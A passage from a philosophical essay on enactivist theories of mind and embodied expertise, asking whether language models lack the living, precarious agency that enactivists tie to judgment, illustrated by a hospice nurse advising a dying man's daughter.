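In 1991 Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published *The Embodied Mind*, which gave the enactive approach its name. They opposed the view that the mind is like a computer that builds an internal model of an independent world. They proposed that cognition is skilful bodily action, and that what an organism deals with depends partly on what it can do. A staircase is a way up for a nurse but an obstacle for a patient in a wheelchair. They also wanted scientists to study lived experience as carefully as behaviour. Maturana's early papers offer little help with this because they describe organisms almost entirely from outside.

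In *Mind in Life*, Thompson (2007) illustrates the difference between the two pictures of mind with a bank machine. Its designers decide which outputs are correct, so any other output is an error. An organism is more like a partner in conversation. No outsider has fixed the right reply in advance, and a bad outcome is a breakdown in understanding.

*The Embodied Mind* describes a simple computer program called Bittorio, which was placed in a random "milieu" of ones and zeros. Its internal pattern changed in response to some of what it met and not to the rest, and the book describes it as bringing forth a domain of significance from random surroundings. Kee (2018), in *Phenomenology and Naturalism in Autopoietic and Radical Enactivism*, doubts that this is interpretation in any sense that would apply to a person, since Bittorio has no feeling, no experience of time and little flexibility.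 Another difficulty is that nothing was good or bad for Bittorio, so it could respond selectively without anything mattering to it.

### Better and worse

Autopoiesis has the same weakness, because a system either produces itself or has ceased to exist. Maturana accepted this and wrote that an organism is either in structural coupling or in disintegration. By this measure, a nurse with a fever is doing as well as a healthy one, since both are alive.

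Maturana also accepted that, on his theory, mistakes lie in the observer's expectations. A dog that plays with a slipper has not misunderstood what slippers are for. A physics student told to measure a tower's height with an altimeter might triangulate it using the instrument's length instead. The teacher may fail him, but Maturana called both the dog's and the student's behaviour flawless. This is an attractive defence of the student but a poor start for a theory of judgment, which has to explain how a decision can be bad even by the standards of the person who makes it.

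Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, tried to find a standard inside the organism. They drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who took metabolism to be the basic fact about life. An organism remains itself only by constantly replacing the matter that makes it up. Unlike a stone, which goes on existing if nothing disturbs it, an organism must keep working to exist and will eventually fail. Enactivists call this condition precariousness. Weber and Varela argued that it gives an organism a concern with continuing to exist, and that things in its surroundings attract or repel it in light of that concern. They distinguished an organism's environment, the physical influences on it, from its world, which is those same influences as they bear on its continued life.

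Weber and Varela knew that a sceptic would say we project this concern onto organisms. Kant had thought that people can't help seeing purposes in organisms, and had left open whether the purposes are really there. Weber and Varela replied, following Jonas, that we are organisms too and know from our own case what it is to want to go on living. This is good evidence that people have such a concern, but much weaker evidence that bacteria do, because we know the wish to live as a feeling, and nobody has shown that bacteria feel anything.

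The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that even a precarious system need not treat anything as better or worse. The enclosure on the grid, for example, repairs its wall only because loose links happen to drift into the gaps. Its catalyst works no faster when the wall has three holes than when it has none, and nothing in the enclosure responds to the approach of collapse. Di Paolo called the missing ability adaptivity. An adaptive system responds differently depending on whether its condition is moving toward or away from the limits of what it can survive, and its response tends to reverse a dangerous change before the system reaches those limits. An organism needs this ability to have degrees of doing well, so that it can be tired, ill or under strain and act on it.

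Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires part of the organism to regulate the rest. To do so, that part must be somewhat independent of the basic metabolism it regulates.

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

Enactivists usually illustrate these ideas with a bacterium in water that has more sugar in one direction. Many bacteria swim in short straight runs, then tumble and set off in a random new direction. Receptors on the cell's surface detect the sugar, and chemical changes inside the cell carry a trace of the level a few seconds earlier. While the level is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so runs toward the sugar last longer than runs away from it. The cell therefore drifts toward the richer water, though it has no map and no picture of sugar.

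Enactivists call it sense-making when an organism evaluates its surroundings as good or bad for its continued existence or way of life. A chemist could describe every sugar molecule in a bacterium's water without mentioning food. Weber and Varela quote an earlier remark of Varela's that sucrose has no significance as food until a bacterium swims toward it and uses it to keep going. This significance depends on facts about the sugar and the cell, but it exists only in relation to something that needs to eat.

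In 1969 the microbiologist Julius Adler reported that bacteria unable to use a certain sugar still swam toward it, and that chemicals with no food value could also attract them. Swimming therefore depends directly on the receptors and only indirectly on whether the cell benefits. This fits Barandiaran and Moreno's idea of a partly independent regulator, and it means a bacterium can make a mistake by swimming toward something useless. But the receptors may be "for" food because they helped earlier bacteria survive. In that case, the standard for a mistake comes from a history of selection, not from the present cell's struggle to stay alive. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on this kind of history when they argue that a language model's internal states can refer to things in the world.

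Enactivists also disagree about how much the word "sense-making" should imply. Thompson holds that "where there is life there is mind", and that the organization of living things already contains a simple version of what minds have. The philosopher Giovanna Colombetti, whom Kee quotes, explains that this means only that an organism has a perspective from which things can matter to it, not that every organism is conscious. Kee objects to using one word for both creatures that feel and creatures that do not, and would reserve "sense-making" for those that feel. Barrett finds that Weber and Varela left the nature of value ambiguous, and that the later work on adaptivity clarified the link between self-production and sense-making but did not remove the ambiguity.

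A nurse also differs considerably from a bacterium. Weber and Varela concede that an animal made of many cells does not produce itself the way a cell does, and say it inherits its autonomy through its nervous system. Enactivists also have to say what an organism's concern is for. If good meant whatever prolongs life, the dying man's treatment would be good because it may give him more weeks, and the daughter would have no question to ask. Jonas saw this problem and wrote that survival alone is an inadequate standard, because it matters what survives. Enactivists can therefore say that the man's concern is to go on as the person he is, with his habits and the people he loves, and that the treatment may threaten this while it extends his life. This is a sensible account of his concern, but very little of it comes from the biology of cells.

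### Enactivists who do without autopoiesis

Some philosophers share the emphasis on action without basing it on self-production. *Living systems*, a critique of the autopoietic branch, sets Alva Noë, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin apart for this reason. According to Noë's sensorimotor theory of perception, to see a cup as round, a person has to know in practice how its look would change if they leaned over or walked past it. This knowledge requires a body that moves, but it isn't obvious that the body must also be able to die.

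Hutto and Myin call their position radical enactivism. They start from the fact that one thing can vary reliably with another without representing it. A tree's rings, for instance, vary with its age but can't be true or false. Hutto and Myin argue that the simplest minds respond to the world without representing it as being any particular way, and they suspect that talk of organisms "creating meaning" reintroduces representation under another name. In Kee's account of their view, thoughts that can be true or false arise only with language and culture.

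These enactivists would judge machines differently. A follower of Noë could be impressed by a robot that explores its surroundings, while a follower of Thompson would want to know what the robot stands to lose. Hutto and Myin give public language a larger role than either, but they think it depends on a basic mind that a language model may not have.

### Whether a model's effective answers count

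Before introducing autopoiesis in the 1978 paper, Maturana asked how anyone recognises cognition. He answered that an observer looks for effective action or successful behaviour. If a rat runs straight to the exit of a maze, we say it knows the way. "We have no other way or criterion that does not prejudge the answer," he wrote, and explicitly included success in language.

If an observer reads a language model's advice to the daughter and finds it as effective as a nurse's, then by this criterion the observer has the same grounds for attributing cognition to the model as to the nurse. Maturana could not object that the model only relates tokens to other tokens, because his pilot only kept dials within limits, and he thought every nervous system does the equivalent.

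A defender of the theory can reply that we use effective action to identify cognition, and that autopoiesis, or self-production, explains it. People identified gold by its colour and shine long before they knew about atoms, and chemists later showed that some shiny yellow lumps were not gold. Biologists might likewise discover that real cognition comes from self-production, in which case the model's answers would only look like the product of cognition.

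Reasoning of this kind is often sound, but here it depends on how much autopoiesis explains. A nurse with excellent judgment and a nurse with terrible judgment produce and repair their own cells equally well, so autopoiesis can't account for the difference in their advice. Structural coupling could account for it, since each nurse has a long history in which patients and colleagues changed how that nurse responds. Maturana defined structural coupling for anything, living or not, that can change its structure and keep its organization. A neural network in training seems to qualify, since errors trigger changes in its weights until its output fits the text. An enactivist may object that separate software makes those changes, whereas a nurse's body changes itself. The difference is real, but the enactivist still has to explain why it should affect the quality of the advice.

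Maturana identified cognition with effective action, which is a matter of what something does, so cognition in his sense looks more like flight than like gold. Flapping explains how birds, bats and insects stay up, but aeroplanes fly without it. Someone who had studied only those animals might have wrongly concluded that flight depends on flapping. Maturana asked what happens in living systems that lets them act effectively. An answer could show at most how living systems do it, and ruling out other ways would take a further argument.

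Later enactivists can give a better reply by asking whose standard the action meets. When a bacterium reaches sugar, it succeeds by a standard set by its own need to eat. The model's advice succeeds by the standards of the daughter and the nurses who admire it, and bad advice would not endanger the model. This reply gives up Maturana's neutral starting point, because he denied that organisms have standards apart from an observer's. Its advantage is that researchers can look for whether a system acts to protect itself as it nears the limits of its survival.

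Even so, the comparison with the bacterium does not quite fit the hospice nurse, because her advice to the daughter does not keep the nurse herself alive. Her advice, like the model's, succeeds or fails by what happens to the father and his family. To use the theory against the model, an enactivist has to explain how having her own life to look after helps the nurse see what matters in someone else's.

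## Judgment as an embodied skill

Enactivists connect the nurse's life with her advice by treating judgment as a skill. On their view, she learned what matters to dying people by nursing them, getting some things wrong and feeling bad about it, rather than by studying principles and applying them.

The idea is much older than enactivism. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that young people can be excellent at mathematics but do not seem to have practical wisdom, the ability to judge what to do in a particular case. He explained that mathematics deals with abstractions, whereas practical wisdom also deals with particulars, which people get to know only through years of experience. A gifted student who fully understands a proof about triangles, and can say that patients deserve honesty, may still have no idea how much a particular frightened patient wants to hear.

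It is unclear what kind of experience the young lack. They may not have come across enough cases. If so, wide reading might help, and a language model has read about more deaths than any nurse will see. Or they may need to have acted in such cases themselves and lived with the results. The enactivist argument depends on this second explanation and draws heavily on a theory of how people become experts.

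### From rules to intuition

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of artificial intelligence, developed the theory with his brother Stuart. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, described how pilots, chess players and language learners pass through five stages. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1991), in *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise*, renamed some of the stages and extended the theory to ethics. One of their main examples is driving:

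| Stage | What the driver does |
|---|---|
| Novice | Changes gear at a set speed |
| Advanced beginner | Changes gear when the engine sounds as if it is racing or straining |
| Competent | Weighs speed, road surface and time, decides that the car is going too fast, then chooses how to slow down |
| Proficient | Senses that the car is going too fast, then works out how to slow down |
| Expert | Lifts a foot off the accelerator without thinking about it |

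A novice can follow the rule about speed by reading a dial. The advanced beginner needs experience, because no description can replace hearing a few engines race. Competent performers notice so much that they have to choose a plan for what to attend to, and there is no rule for choosing it. They therefore take the results personally, and "mistakes are felt in the pit of the stomach". After many such episodes, they immediately see a situation the right way. Experts also respond without working out what to do.

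To show how little an expert needs to calculate, the Dreyfus brothers had the international chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding numbers presented at about one a second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Games by one player are weak evidence, but they suggest that an expert can play well without much conscious analysis.

The 1980 report also describes an experiment in which 22 of 24 people could work out which envelopes to turn over to check the rule that every sealed letter had a fivepenny stamp. Only seven managed it when arbitrary symbols replaced the letters and stamps, although the logic was the same. In another study it describes, judges setting bail in a laboratory followed published guidelines, but in court they relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. The brothers thought that experience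 had taught the judges to trust experts over rules. But busy judges might also just defer to whoever is in the room, so their departure from the guidelines does not show that they judge well.

To show how ethical skill develops, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus imagine a child who has learned never to lie and tells a killer where a friend is. The friend dies, and the child feels guilty and learns that the rule needs exceptions. The child then adopts a maxim, such as not lying unless the truth might seriously hurt someone, but sometimes regrets following that too. With enough experience, the child becomes an adult who lies or tells the truth as the situation requires, without consulting a rule.

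A driver who misjudges a bend skids, and a chess player who blunders loses. Dreyfus and Dreyfus admit that ethics has no such test. They say that an expert in ethics does what accepted ethical experts do and approve of, and that learners must come to feel the socially appropriate satisfaction or regret. They call this circular, though not viciously so, but the circularity is still a serious weakness. If the experienced nurses at a hospice defer to the loudest relative, a new nurse who learns to feel comfortable doing so becomes an expert by this standard. Experience may not correct her, because she never finds out how a patient who stopped treatment would have fared if he had continued.

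### What bodily feeling contributes

Feelings are important in the theory because learners learn from regret, fear and relief what they can't learn from rules. The neurologist Antonio Damasio came to a similar view by studying people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. His patient Elliot had such damage after surgery for a brain tumour. Elliot was still highly intelligent and did well on tests of moral and social reasoning, but he could not hold down a job, went bankrupt and divorced. He could list his options and their likely results but had great trouble choosing one. He also seemed to feel very little about what had happened to him.

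Damasio proposed that experience attaches bodily feelings to kinds of situation. When a similar choice comes up, the feeling returns, perhaps as a tight stomach, and steers the person toward or away from an option before they have analysed it. He called these feelings somatic markers, from the Greek word for body.

His group tested the idea with a card game now known as the Iowa gambling task. Players start with $2,000 in play money and pick cards one at a time from four decks, without knowing that the game will end after 100 cards. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty:

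| Decks | Payment per card | Penalties over ten cards | Result over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | $250 loss |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | $250 gain |

In a 1997 study, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested ten healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage. They measured slight changes in sweating and paused the game at intervals to ask the players what they thought was going on. Healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, and began to avoid those decks, before they could say that anything was wrong. By about card 50 they had a hunch about which decks were bad. Seven of the ten eventually worked out how the game was set up, and the other three chose well anyway. None of the patients showed the early sweating response. Three of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

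Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged part of this in 2004. They suspected that the original questions were too broad to bring out everything players knew. They had healthy people play the game and asked them much more specific questions, including how good each deck was and what they expected it to pay. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, and their answers showed this knowledge more reliably than their choices did. The game therefore gives little support to the idea that bodily signals guide players before they consciously know which decks are better.

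That experiment did not explain why the patients chose badly, but Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah suggested a reason in 2005. The bad decks begin with large wins, so players have to give up an early preference. When the researchers reordered the cards so that losses came sooner, patients with this kind of damage did as well as healthy people. These patients may therefore have trouble giving up an early preference, rather than lacking a bodily warning. People with spinal injuries at the neck, whose brains receive less feedback from the body, have also played the game as well as uninjured people. Damasio can allow for this because he thinks the brain can sometimes imitate the body's feedback. But then the decision depends on a signal in the brain, and the body may not have to do anything at the time.

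The patients' difficulties make it likely that human decisions rely on brain systems that also handle emotion, and Elliot's life suggests that intelligence alone can't replace them. But this doesn't show that every judge needs such systems, just as a petrol car's need for a fuel pump doesn't show that an electric car needs one. In the card game, a short program could track each deck's average payout and soon prefer the good decks without feeling anything. A defender of feeling can fairly reply that the game scores every player in dollars, whereas nobody gives the nurse a figure for how bad another month of nausea would be, and people may need feelings to weigh such things. That is plausible, but the gambling task can't test it.

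### Ethical know-how

In *Ethical Know-How*, three lectures published in English in 1999, Varela used Dreyfus's account of expertise to argue against the view that acting well means following abstract rules. Someone who sees an accident in the street may run to help without consulting a principle. Varela thought that most good conduct is like this, and that people usually deliberate only when their practised responses fail. He called the ability to respond well immediately "ethical know-how". He accepted that societies need rules, but thought that wise people can set a rule aside when the situation calls for it.

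A bigot also responds without thinking, so immediate responses need training. Varela looked to Asian traditions for a way to train them, especially to the work of Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC. Mencius believed that people are born with good inclinations and have to cultivate them. Varela drew three practices from his work. Attention means noticing the situation and one's own inclination without looking for personal gain. Extension means carrying a good response from a case where it comes easily to one where it doesn't. In Mencius's example, a king spares an ox because he can't bear its frightened look on the way to slaughter, and Mencius urges him to extend the same feeling to his people. Intelligent awareness keeps the response from becoming automatic.

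Varela took from Buddhism the idea that nobody has a fixed self at the centre of their mind. He argued that the self is a shifting pattern of processes, which he called a virtual self. In the Buddhist traditions he drew on, clinging to a self is a source of suffering, and compassion comes more freely as people stop clinging. For example, a nurse who worries less about seeming wise can give more attention to the daughter.

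Varela's ethics fits awkwardly with the biology he helped to develop. In that biology, things have value for an organism because it is concerned with its own survival, yet his ethics asks people to become less attached to that concern. An enactivist could reply that only a creature with a self to protect can learn to stop protecting it. But then having a life to look after is the nurse's starting point, and it may hinder good advice as much as it helps.

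Gallagher (2024), in *An Adventure in Ethics*, argues that Dreyfus neglected deliberation, the influence of other people and any conception of the good. The last omission matters because Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness. A clever criminal or terrorist may read a situation perfectly and know what to do, but lacks wisdom, which includes knowing what is good. Gallagher recalls that Dreyfus seemed not to recognise this distinction when they discussed wisdom before an audience of Olympic coaches in Oslo. Varela does have a conception of the good, which is to act with compassion and reduce suffering.

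Aristotle also thought that people become wise largely by spending time with good people and doing what they do. Dreyfus mentioned teachers and apprentices without explaining how an apprentice learns from a teacher. Varela went a little further by describing the ethical expert as a full participant in a community, though he did not develop the idea.

Gallagher thinks Dreyfus and Varela were both wrong about deliberation. Dreyfus believed that reflection disrupts an expert's performance, and the 1980 report describes pilots who fly worse when they suddenly think about what they are doing. He and his brother also denied that complicated situations always call for deliberation, because a complicated chess position may be familiar to a grandmaster. Varela wanted experts to be mindful of what they were doing, but he shared Dreyfus's distrust of deliberation. Gallagher replies that people need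 deliberation to set up rules and institutions, and that it is itself a skill, which includes knowing when to deliberate and with whom.

The hospice example supports Gallagher. The nurse may know by intuition to close the door, sit down and let the daughter speak first. But whether the father should continue treatment depends on what the doctors expect and what he wants, and a nurse who answered that question immediately by intuition would be a worse judge. If deliberation is part of judgment, some of judgment takes place in words, where language models are strongest.

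### Making sense together

De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, give a fuller account of what other people contribute. They describe two strangers who meet in a narrow corridor and both step to the same side, then both to the other. Each wants to get past, but their combined movements keep them facing each other. In another example, a slight delay on a video call changes what both people say. One praises a presentation, hears no reply, takes the silence for disagreement and qualifies her praise. The other, who may have liked the presentation just as much, then gives a lukewarm answer.

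They conclude from such cases that an interaction can develop in a way that neither person controls. In what they call participatory sense-making, people coordinate how they make sense of things and can reach meanings that none of them could have reached alone. Each person must remain able to act independently, as a dancer does even when following a partner's lead, unlike a doll carried around the floor.

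Suppose the nurse asks the daughter how her father is sleeping. The daughter starts to answer and stops, and the nurse waits. Then the daughter says he has promised to be at her wedding in June. Until then, neither had thought that he might be enduring the treatment for her sake. On the enactive view, this understanding belongs to the conversation itself, including its pauses and glances.

The corridor and the video call also show that an interaction can produce an outcome that neither person wants. The nurse and the daughter might comfort each other so well that they settle on an answer without asking him. Participatory sense-making helps explain how people reach a shared view, but the same process can lead them to a bad one.

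In *Emotion and ethics*, Colombetti and Torrance (2009) apply the idea to a case from a handbook for carers. Audrey has advanced dementia and can say only a few phrases. A care assistant spoons food into her mouth while looking out of the window, and Audrey's eyes search for a face. Later an untrained volunteer sits close to her, holds her gaze and slowly gives her sips of tea, and both of them beam. Colombetti and Torrance argue that we should assess the interaction before the individuals and be slower to praise or blame either person, because each one's behaviour reinforced the other's. They are right that the two encounters differ in ways that a record of what Audrey ate and drank would not show. Their argument about blame is less convincing, because Audrey was looking for a face and the assistant could have turned round.

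Di Paolo and De Jaegher later developed these ideas into an enactive ethics. In *Introduction*, an overview of an issue of the journal *Topoi*, Dierckxsens (2022) explains that in their account people acquire ethical know-how through interactions that also change who they are. This involves attention to difference, attunement to values and norms, and consciousness raising. In the hospice, the nurse would have to notice that this family may not think about death as she does. She could fail by pressing her own view on them, or by saying that it is up to them and leaving the room. Consciousness raising may offer a way out of the circle in Dreyfus's account, since nurses who compare their experiences might realise that they have all been deferring to the loudest relative.

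### From how people cope to how they ought to act

The nurses can see this deference as a mistake only if they have a standard that doesn't come from their shared habits. Gallagher reports a general version of this objection from Hutto, one of the enactivists who don't rely on autopoiesis. Hutto argues that enactivism describes how organisms make sense of their surroundings, which can't establish how they ought to act, so ethical guidance has to come from somewhere else. His targets include De Jaegher and Di Paolo.

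An enactivist might answer that living things already have standards, since sugar is good for a bacterium whether or not anyone says so. But this kind of standard covers only what is good for the organism itself. A confidence trickster may read his victims well, adjust to every hesitation and make a comfortable living from it, and a complete description of his skill would still not include a reason for him to stop.

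Gallagher thinks that Varela escapes the objection because he took his conception of the good from Buddhism rather than trying to derive it from biology. Varela's ethics is therefore consistent with enactivism but not based on it, and Gallagher grants that it could be equally consistent with rival theories of mind. He adds that facts about how people act may still constrain what an ethical theory can reasonably require of them.

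This reply answers Hutto, but it weakens the case that judgment requires a living body. If people get their conception of the good from a tradition, they do not get it from being alive, and people pass traditions on partly in writing. Enactivists can respond that Buddhists practise compassion as well as read about it, and that someone may know all the texts and still lack it. Yet even a compassionate nurse would not know from compassion alone what to tell the daughter. The wish to reduce her father's suffering is a reason to stop the treatment if he finds the sickness hardest to bear, and a reason to continue if he most dreads missing the wedding.

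## The enactive case against language models

Enactivists developed these accounts of skill, compassion and conversation by studying people and other living things. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, several applied the same ideas to language models. Most concluded that a model, which has no life of its own to sustain, can produce sentences but can't take part in language as people do. The cognitive scientist Tom Froese now thinks the models' fluency is a problem for enactivism itself.

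### Language as something people do

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, trace the most excited claims about language models to two assumptions. The first, language completeness, is that a language such as English is a distinct and complete thing whose essential features a model can capture. The second, data completeness, is that data can capture the whole of a language. Someone could hold the first without the second by thinking that English is a complete system but that no collection of text contains all of it. Birhane and McGann reject both. They regard language as a way of acting, much as Maturana did when he turned the word into a verb, and argue that such an activity has no finished form for a model to copy.

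Birhane and McGann identify three features of human language that models lack. The first is embodiment. People talk with their posture, breath and timing as well as their words, so when the nurse pulls up a chair, the daughter knows this will not be a quick chat. The second is participation, since people work out together what they mean, as the nurse and the daughter did when the wedding came up. The third is precariousness. A conversation can break down, as an organism can, and the nurse may lose the family's trust with one clumsy sentence. Birhane and McGann think current designs are probably incompatible with these features in principle, so models in their present form can't be linguistic agents as people are.

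Their main illustration is algospeak, the coded language people use to get past software that hides or removes social media posts containing certain words. For example, people who want to discuss suicide may write "unalive" instead of "kill". If the software starts detecting the new word, they find another. They do this because they have something to lose, such as an account, an income or contact with others in the same situation.

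Algospeak, the coded vocabulary people use to avoid content moderation, is a good example of changing a language to get something done. It is weaker evidence of limits on what models can understand. Current models can explain "unalive", and they can often work out an unfamiliar substitute from the rest of the sentence. They can also invent a code word on request, but they don't need one, because moderation can't cut them off from friends. The example therefore supports Birhane and McGann's point about precariousness better than their doubts about how much of a language data can capture.

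The education researcher Stephen Downes replied that he knew of nobody who thinks models are complete in either sense. Downes has a point, since a developer can admit that text leaves out a great deal and still think it contains enough. To advise the daughter well, a model needs only the part of English that bears on her father's treatment, and the argument from completeness does not show that this part is missing. But his reply does not address the three features, which matter more to the enactive case than the two assumptions do.

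Gahrn-Andersen (2026), in *Human languaging and large language models*, accepts that Maturana's concept of languaging excludes language models because they are allopoietic, meaning that others made them and they produce something other than themselves. But he concludes that "languaging" is the wrong concept for studying what happens between people and models. He prefers the broader concept of "enlanguaged cognition", and argues that models differ from ordinary tools because they carry on a dialogue, work across many situations and actively shape how people think. A thermometer gives a nurse a number, but a model that explains a drug to her, summarises her notes and drafts her letter to the family could affect how she understands the whole case, even if it does not engage in languaging.

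### Caring and irritation

Other enactivists argue that models differ from people in what they care about. Chemero (2023), in *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*, argues that a science of cognition has to study people as embodied, social animals. In his university's account of the paper, *AI not intelligent like its maker* (University of Cincinnati, 2023), he grants that AI is intelligent in the everyday sense but denies that it is intelligent in the way people are, because models "don't give a damn", a phrase associated with the philosopher John Haugeland. In his view, we care about our survival and surroundings because we have living bodies and live among other people in a material world.

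Chemero also connects this indifference with the models' tendency to make things up, since they neither know nor care whether what they write is true. But a thermometer doesn't care about the truth either, and a good one is reliable. The accuracy of a model's answers depends on what its training rewarded. Its indifference is a reason to check how developers trained it, but the daughter would have as much reason to check the training of a nurse who cared very much but had learned from bad textbooks.

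In *Computers Don’t Actually Do Anything*, an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, the philosopher Alva Noë argues that language models lack irritation. He describes the human animal as "a creature of disturbance" that is never free of discomfort. In his view, this discomfort makes people reorient themselves and do things differently, and without it there would be no language, games or goals. He quotes Jonas, who saw irritability as the germ of having a world at all. Noë also denies that people become speakers or painters by training on large data sets. He argues that a child who learns a language is learning to work, flirt, pray and negotiate, not to generate the next token.

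Noë's theory of perception seemed to allow that a machine that explores its surroundings could perceive. The essay sets a stricter requirement, which brings him closer to Thompson, but it is not clear how strict. If a disturbance is any mismatch that leads a system to change, training disturbs a model billions of times. Noë evidently means a disturbance that bothers someone. His argument then depends on feeling, and he would have to explain why a creature that feels irritation can do things that a system driven by plain error signals can't.

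### A test for agency

The philosophers Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros offer a more exact test. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, a paper they have since revised, use a definition that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde published in 2009. Those three had compared definitions of agency from software engineering, robotics, philosophy and psychology. The common core was "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms". They broke this down into three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient, and a bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all of them:

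| Condition | What it requires | How the bacterium meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | The system produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings | Its metabolism makes its parts and the membrane around them |
| Normativity | The way it sustains itself makes some things good for it and others bad | Sugar feeds the metabolism, while a poison damages it |
| Interactional asymmetry | The system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings and regulates them by its own norms | It swims up the gradient and absorbs the sugar |

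Each condition builds on the one above it. Sugar is good for the bacterium because of how the bacterium produces itself, and swimming counts as an action because it serves that good. If a current carried the cell to the sugar, the cell would benefit without acting. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a nurse whose care serves a hospital patient's needs but is not the patient's action.

They don't think that all norms come from metabolism. A person is also a network of habits that support one another and grow stronger as the person acts on them. Someone who identifies as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right, even though their survival doesn't depend on it. In the same way, sitting down with families may be part of who the nurse is, so that when she hurries past one, she fails by her own standard. This improves on the biology of cells, which couldn't explain why one living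 nurse judges better than another. It also loosens the tie to biology, because a self-sustaining network of habits is a pattern of organization that something other than an organism could conceivably have.

A language model fails the condition of individuality, in their view, because people build it and keep it running. Using it doesn't change its weights, so what it does doesn't even directly affect it. It is also hard to say what should be tested, since the candidates include the text passing through, the fixed weights that transform it and the chips underneath, which work the same way whatever program they run. The nurse also depends on other people, for food and wages, but her body turns the food into its own tissue.

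The claim that a model's activity doesn't affect it is true of ordinary use but less true of training. When developers reward a model for solving problems, its own attempts determine which weights change and how. In Constitutional AI, which Barandiaran and Almendros describe, a model criticises and rewrites its answers according to written principles, and developers then train it on the rewritten versions. Here the model's activity shapes it, although it does not run the process or set the principles.

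Another enactive objection concerns normativity, and holds that a language model has no standards of its own. Developers choose the mathematical function that measures its errors during training, and nothing goes worse for the model when an answer is bad. Barandiaran and Almendros support this by observing that ChatGPT often repeated failed responses and could identify a mistake when asked but did not "realize" it unprompted. That observation is now dated, because newer models check and revisit their intermediate steps without being told to. The philosophical point still holds, because a system can find errors without having standards of its own, as a spelling checker does.

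Barandiaran and Almendros describe the model's output as "purpose-structured", because the model learned from texts that people wrote for a purpose, and "purpose-bounded", because further training keeps the output within limits that people find sensible. They deny that the output is purposeful. One could object that the nurse's standards also came from outside, from teachers, colleagues and patients. They can answer that she has since built a life around those standards and would lose part of herself if she gave them up. A model may state its principles and stick to them throughout a conversation, but on their account its continued existence does not depend on doing so.

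Barandiaran and Almendros reach a mixed verdict on whether language models have interactional asymmetry. A bare model does nothing until it gets a prompt, and then, in their image, it rolls downhill to the next output. But each token it writes becomes part of its input, so it partly reshapes the hill as it goes. Developers increase this effect by adding notes, plans, self-review, tools and other models to work with. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the result to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides himself with photographs and written instructions.

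They thought it was too early to say whether such systems could operate even as if they were agents, because the systems still scored far below people on tests of long tasks. Models have since begun to run engineering projects for days on a single instruction, which makes it much harder to describe them as merely reacting. But better performance cannot help them meet the other two conditions, because a system can complete any number of projects without producing itself or having anything at stake in them.

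For the same reason, the daughter can learn little about the quality of the advice from the model's failure on the test. A bacterium passes the test but can't give advice. If Barandiaran and Almendros are right, the model is not an agent and did not give its answer for reasons of its own. That is a strong reason not to call it a judge. An objection to the answer itself would also need the premise that only an agent can reliably produce good answers to questions like hers, and their own account of what models are makes that premise hard to defend.

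### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros think we should describe what models do as well as what they lack. They distinguish between actions and operations. An agent defines an action from within, whereas a machine carries out an operation, which an outsider defines by its end state. They use "task" as a neutral word for something that either an agent or a machine can complete. The nurse acts when she answers the daughter, and the model performs an operation when it answers her, but both complete the task of advising her.

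They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton". It is an automaton because it runs without supervision but does not set its own norms. It is an interlocutor because it converses with people and also stands between them and nearly everything other people have put into digital text. They also call it a "library-that-talks". GPT-3, the 2020 model they describe in most detail, was trained on the equivalent of about two million books, which they estimate would take 4,000 lifetimes to read. A model has no living body, but they suggest that this written corpus (Latin for "body") is a kind of body, because it carries traces of the experience and purposes of the people who wrote it.

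Barandiaran and Almendros think the user's side of the conversation also matters. People often imagine talking to an absent friend and supply the friend's replies themselves. With a chatbot, the replies come from outside, but the user still imagines the person behind them. They call this imagined person a phantom, but they think the experience of conversation is still real.

They nonetheless reject the label "stochastic parrot", which Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability, as unfair to both parrots and models. Parrots are living agents that adapt to new surroundings, which no model is. Models do far more than recombine words by their frequencies. A system that simply stored the probability of every possible continuation could not work, because the universe does not contain enough text to train it. A model has to compress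 its training text into a structure that can handle sentences nobody has written before.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a description of a system's smallest steps rarely settles what the whole can do. Individual neurons are also noisy and dumb. Searle's Chinese room has us judge a whole system by imagining one man following its rules. Barandiaran and Almendros calculate that a man doing this for GPT-3, at ten seconds a multiplication and 40 hours a week, would need around 500 million years to summarise a short essay. They conclude that intuitions which worked at one scale may fail at another. This is a good reason to distrust our sense that the room obviously doesn't understand Chinese, though it doesn't prove that it does.

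The label also worries Barandiaran and Almendros because they think models have real power to change how people act. If models were only parrots, the main danger would be that people take them too seriously, and explaining how they work would remove most of it. Their example is writing. Suppose the daughter is composing a message to her brother, and the software completes her sentence with "Dad wouldn't want to go on like this." It sounds like her, and she keeps it. She may then find that she has taken a position on the treatment before weighing it. They call such cases "midtended", because the intention forms between the person and the machine. A system that is not an agent can shape a judgment for which the person is still responsible.

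Floridi has described AI as agency without intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros reverse this, suggesting "(collective) intelligence without agency". In doing so, they concede a lot to those who think competent performance is enough. If the model contains the intelligence of thousands of nurses and families and can apply it to a new case, then much of what the daughter wanted from a judge is there, though nobody in particular is offering it.

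### The glove without a hand

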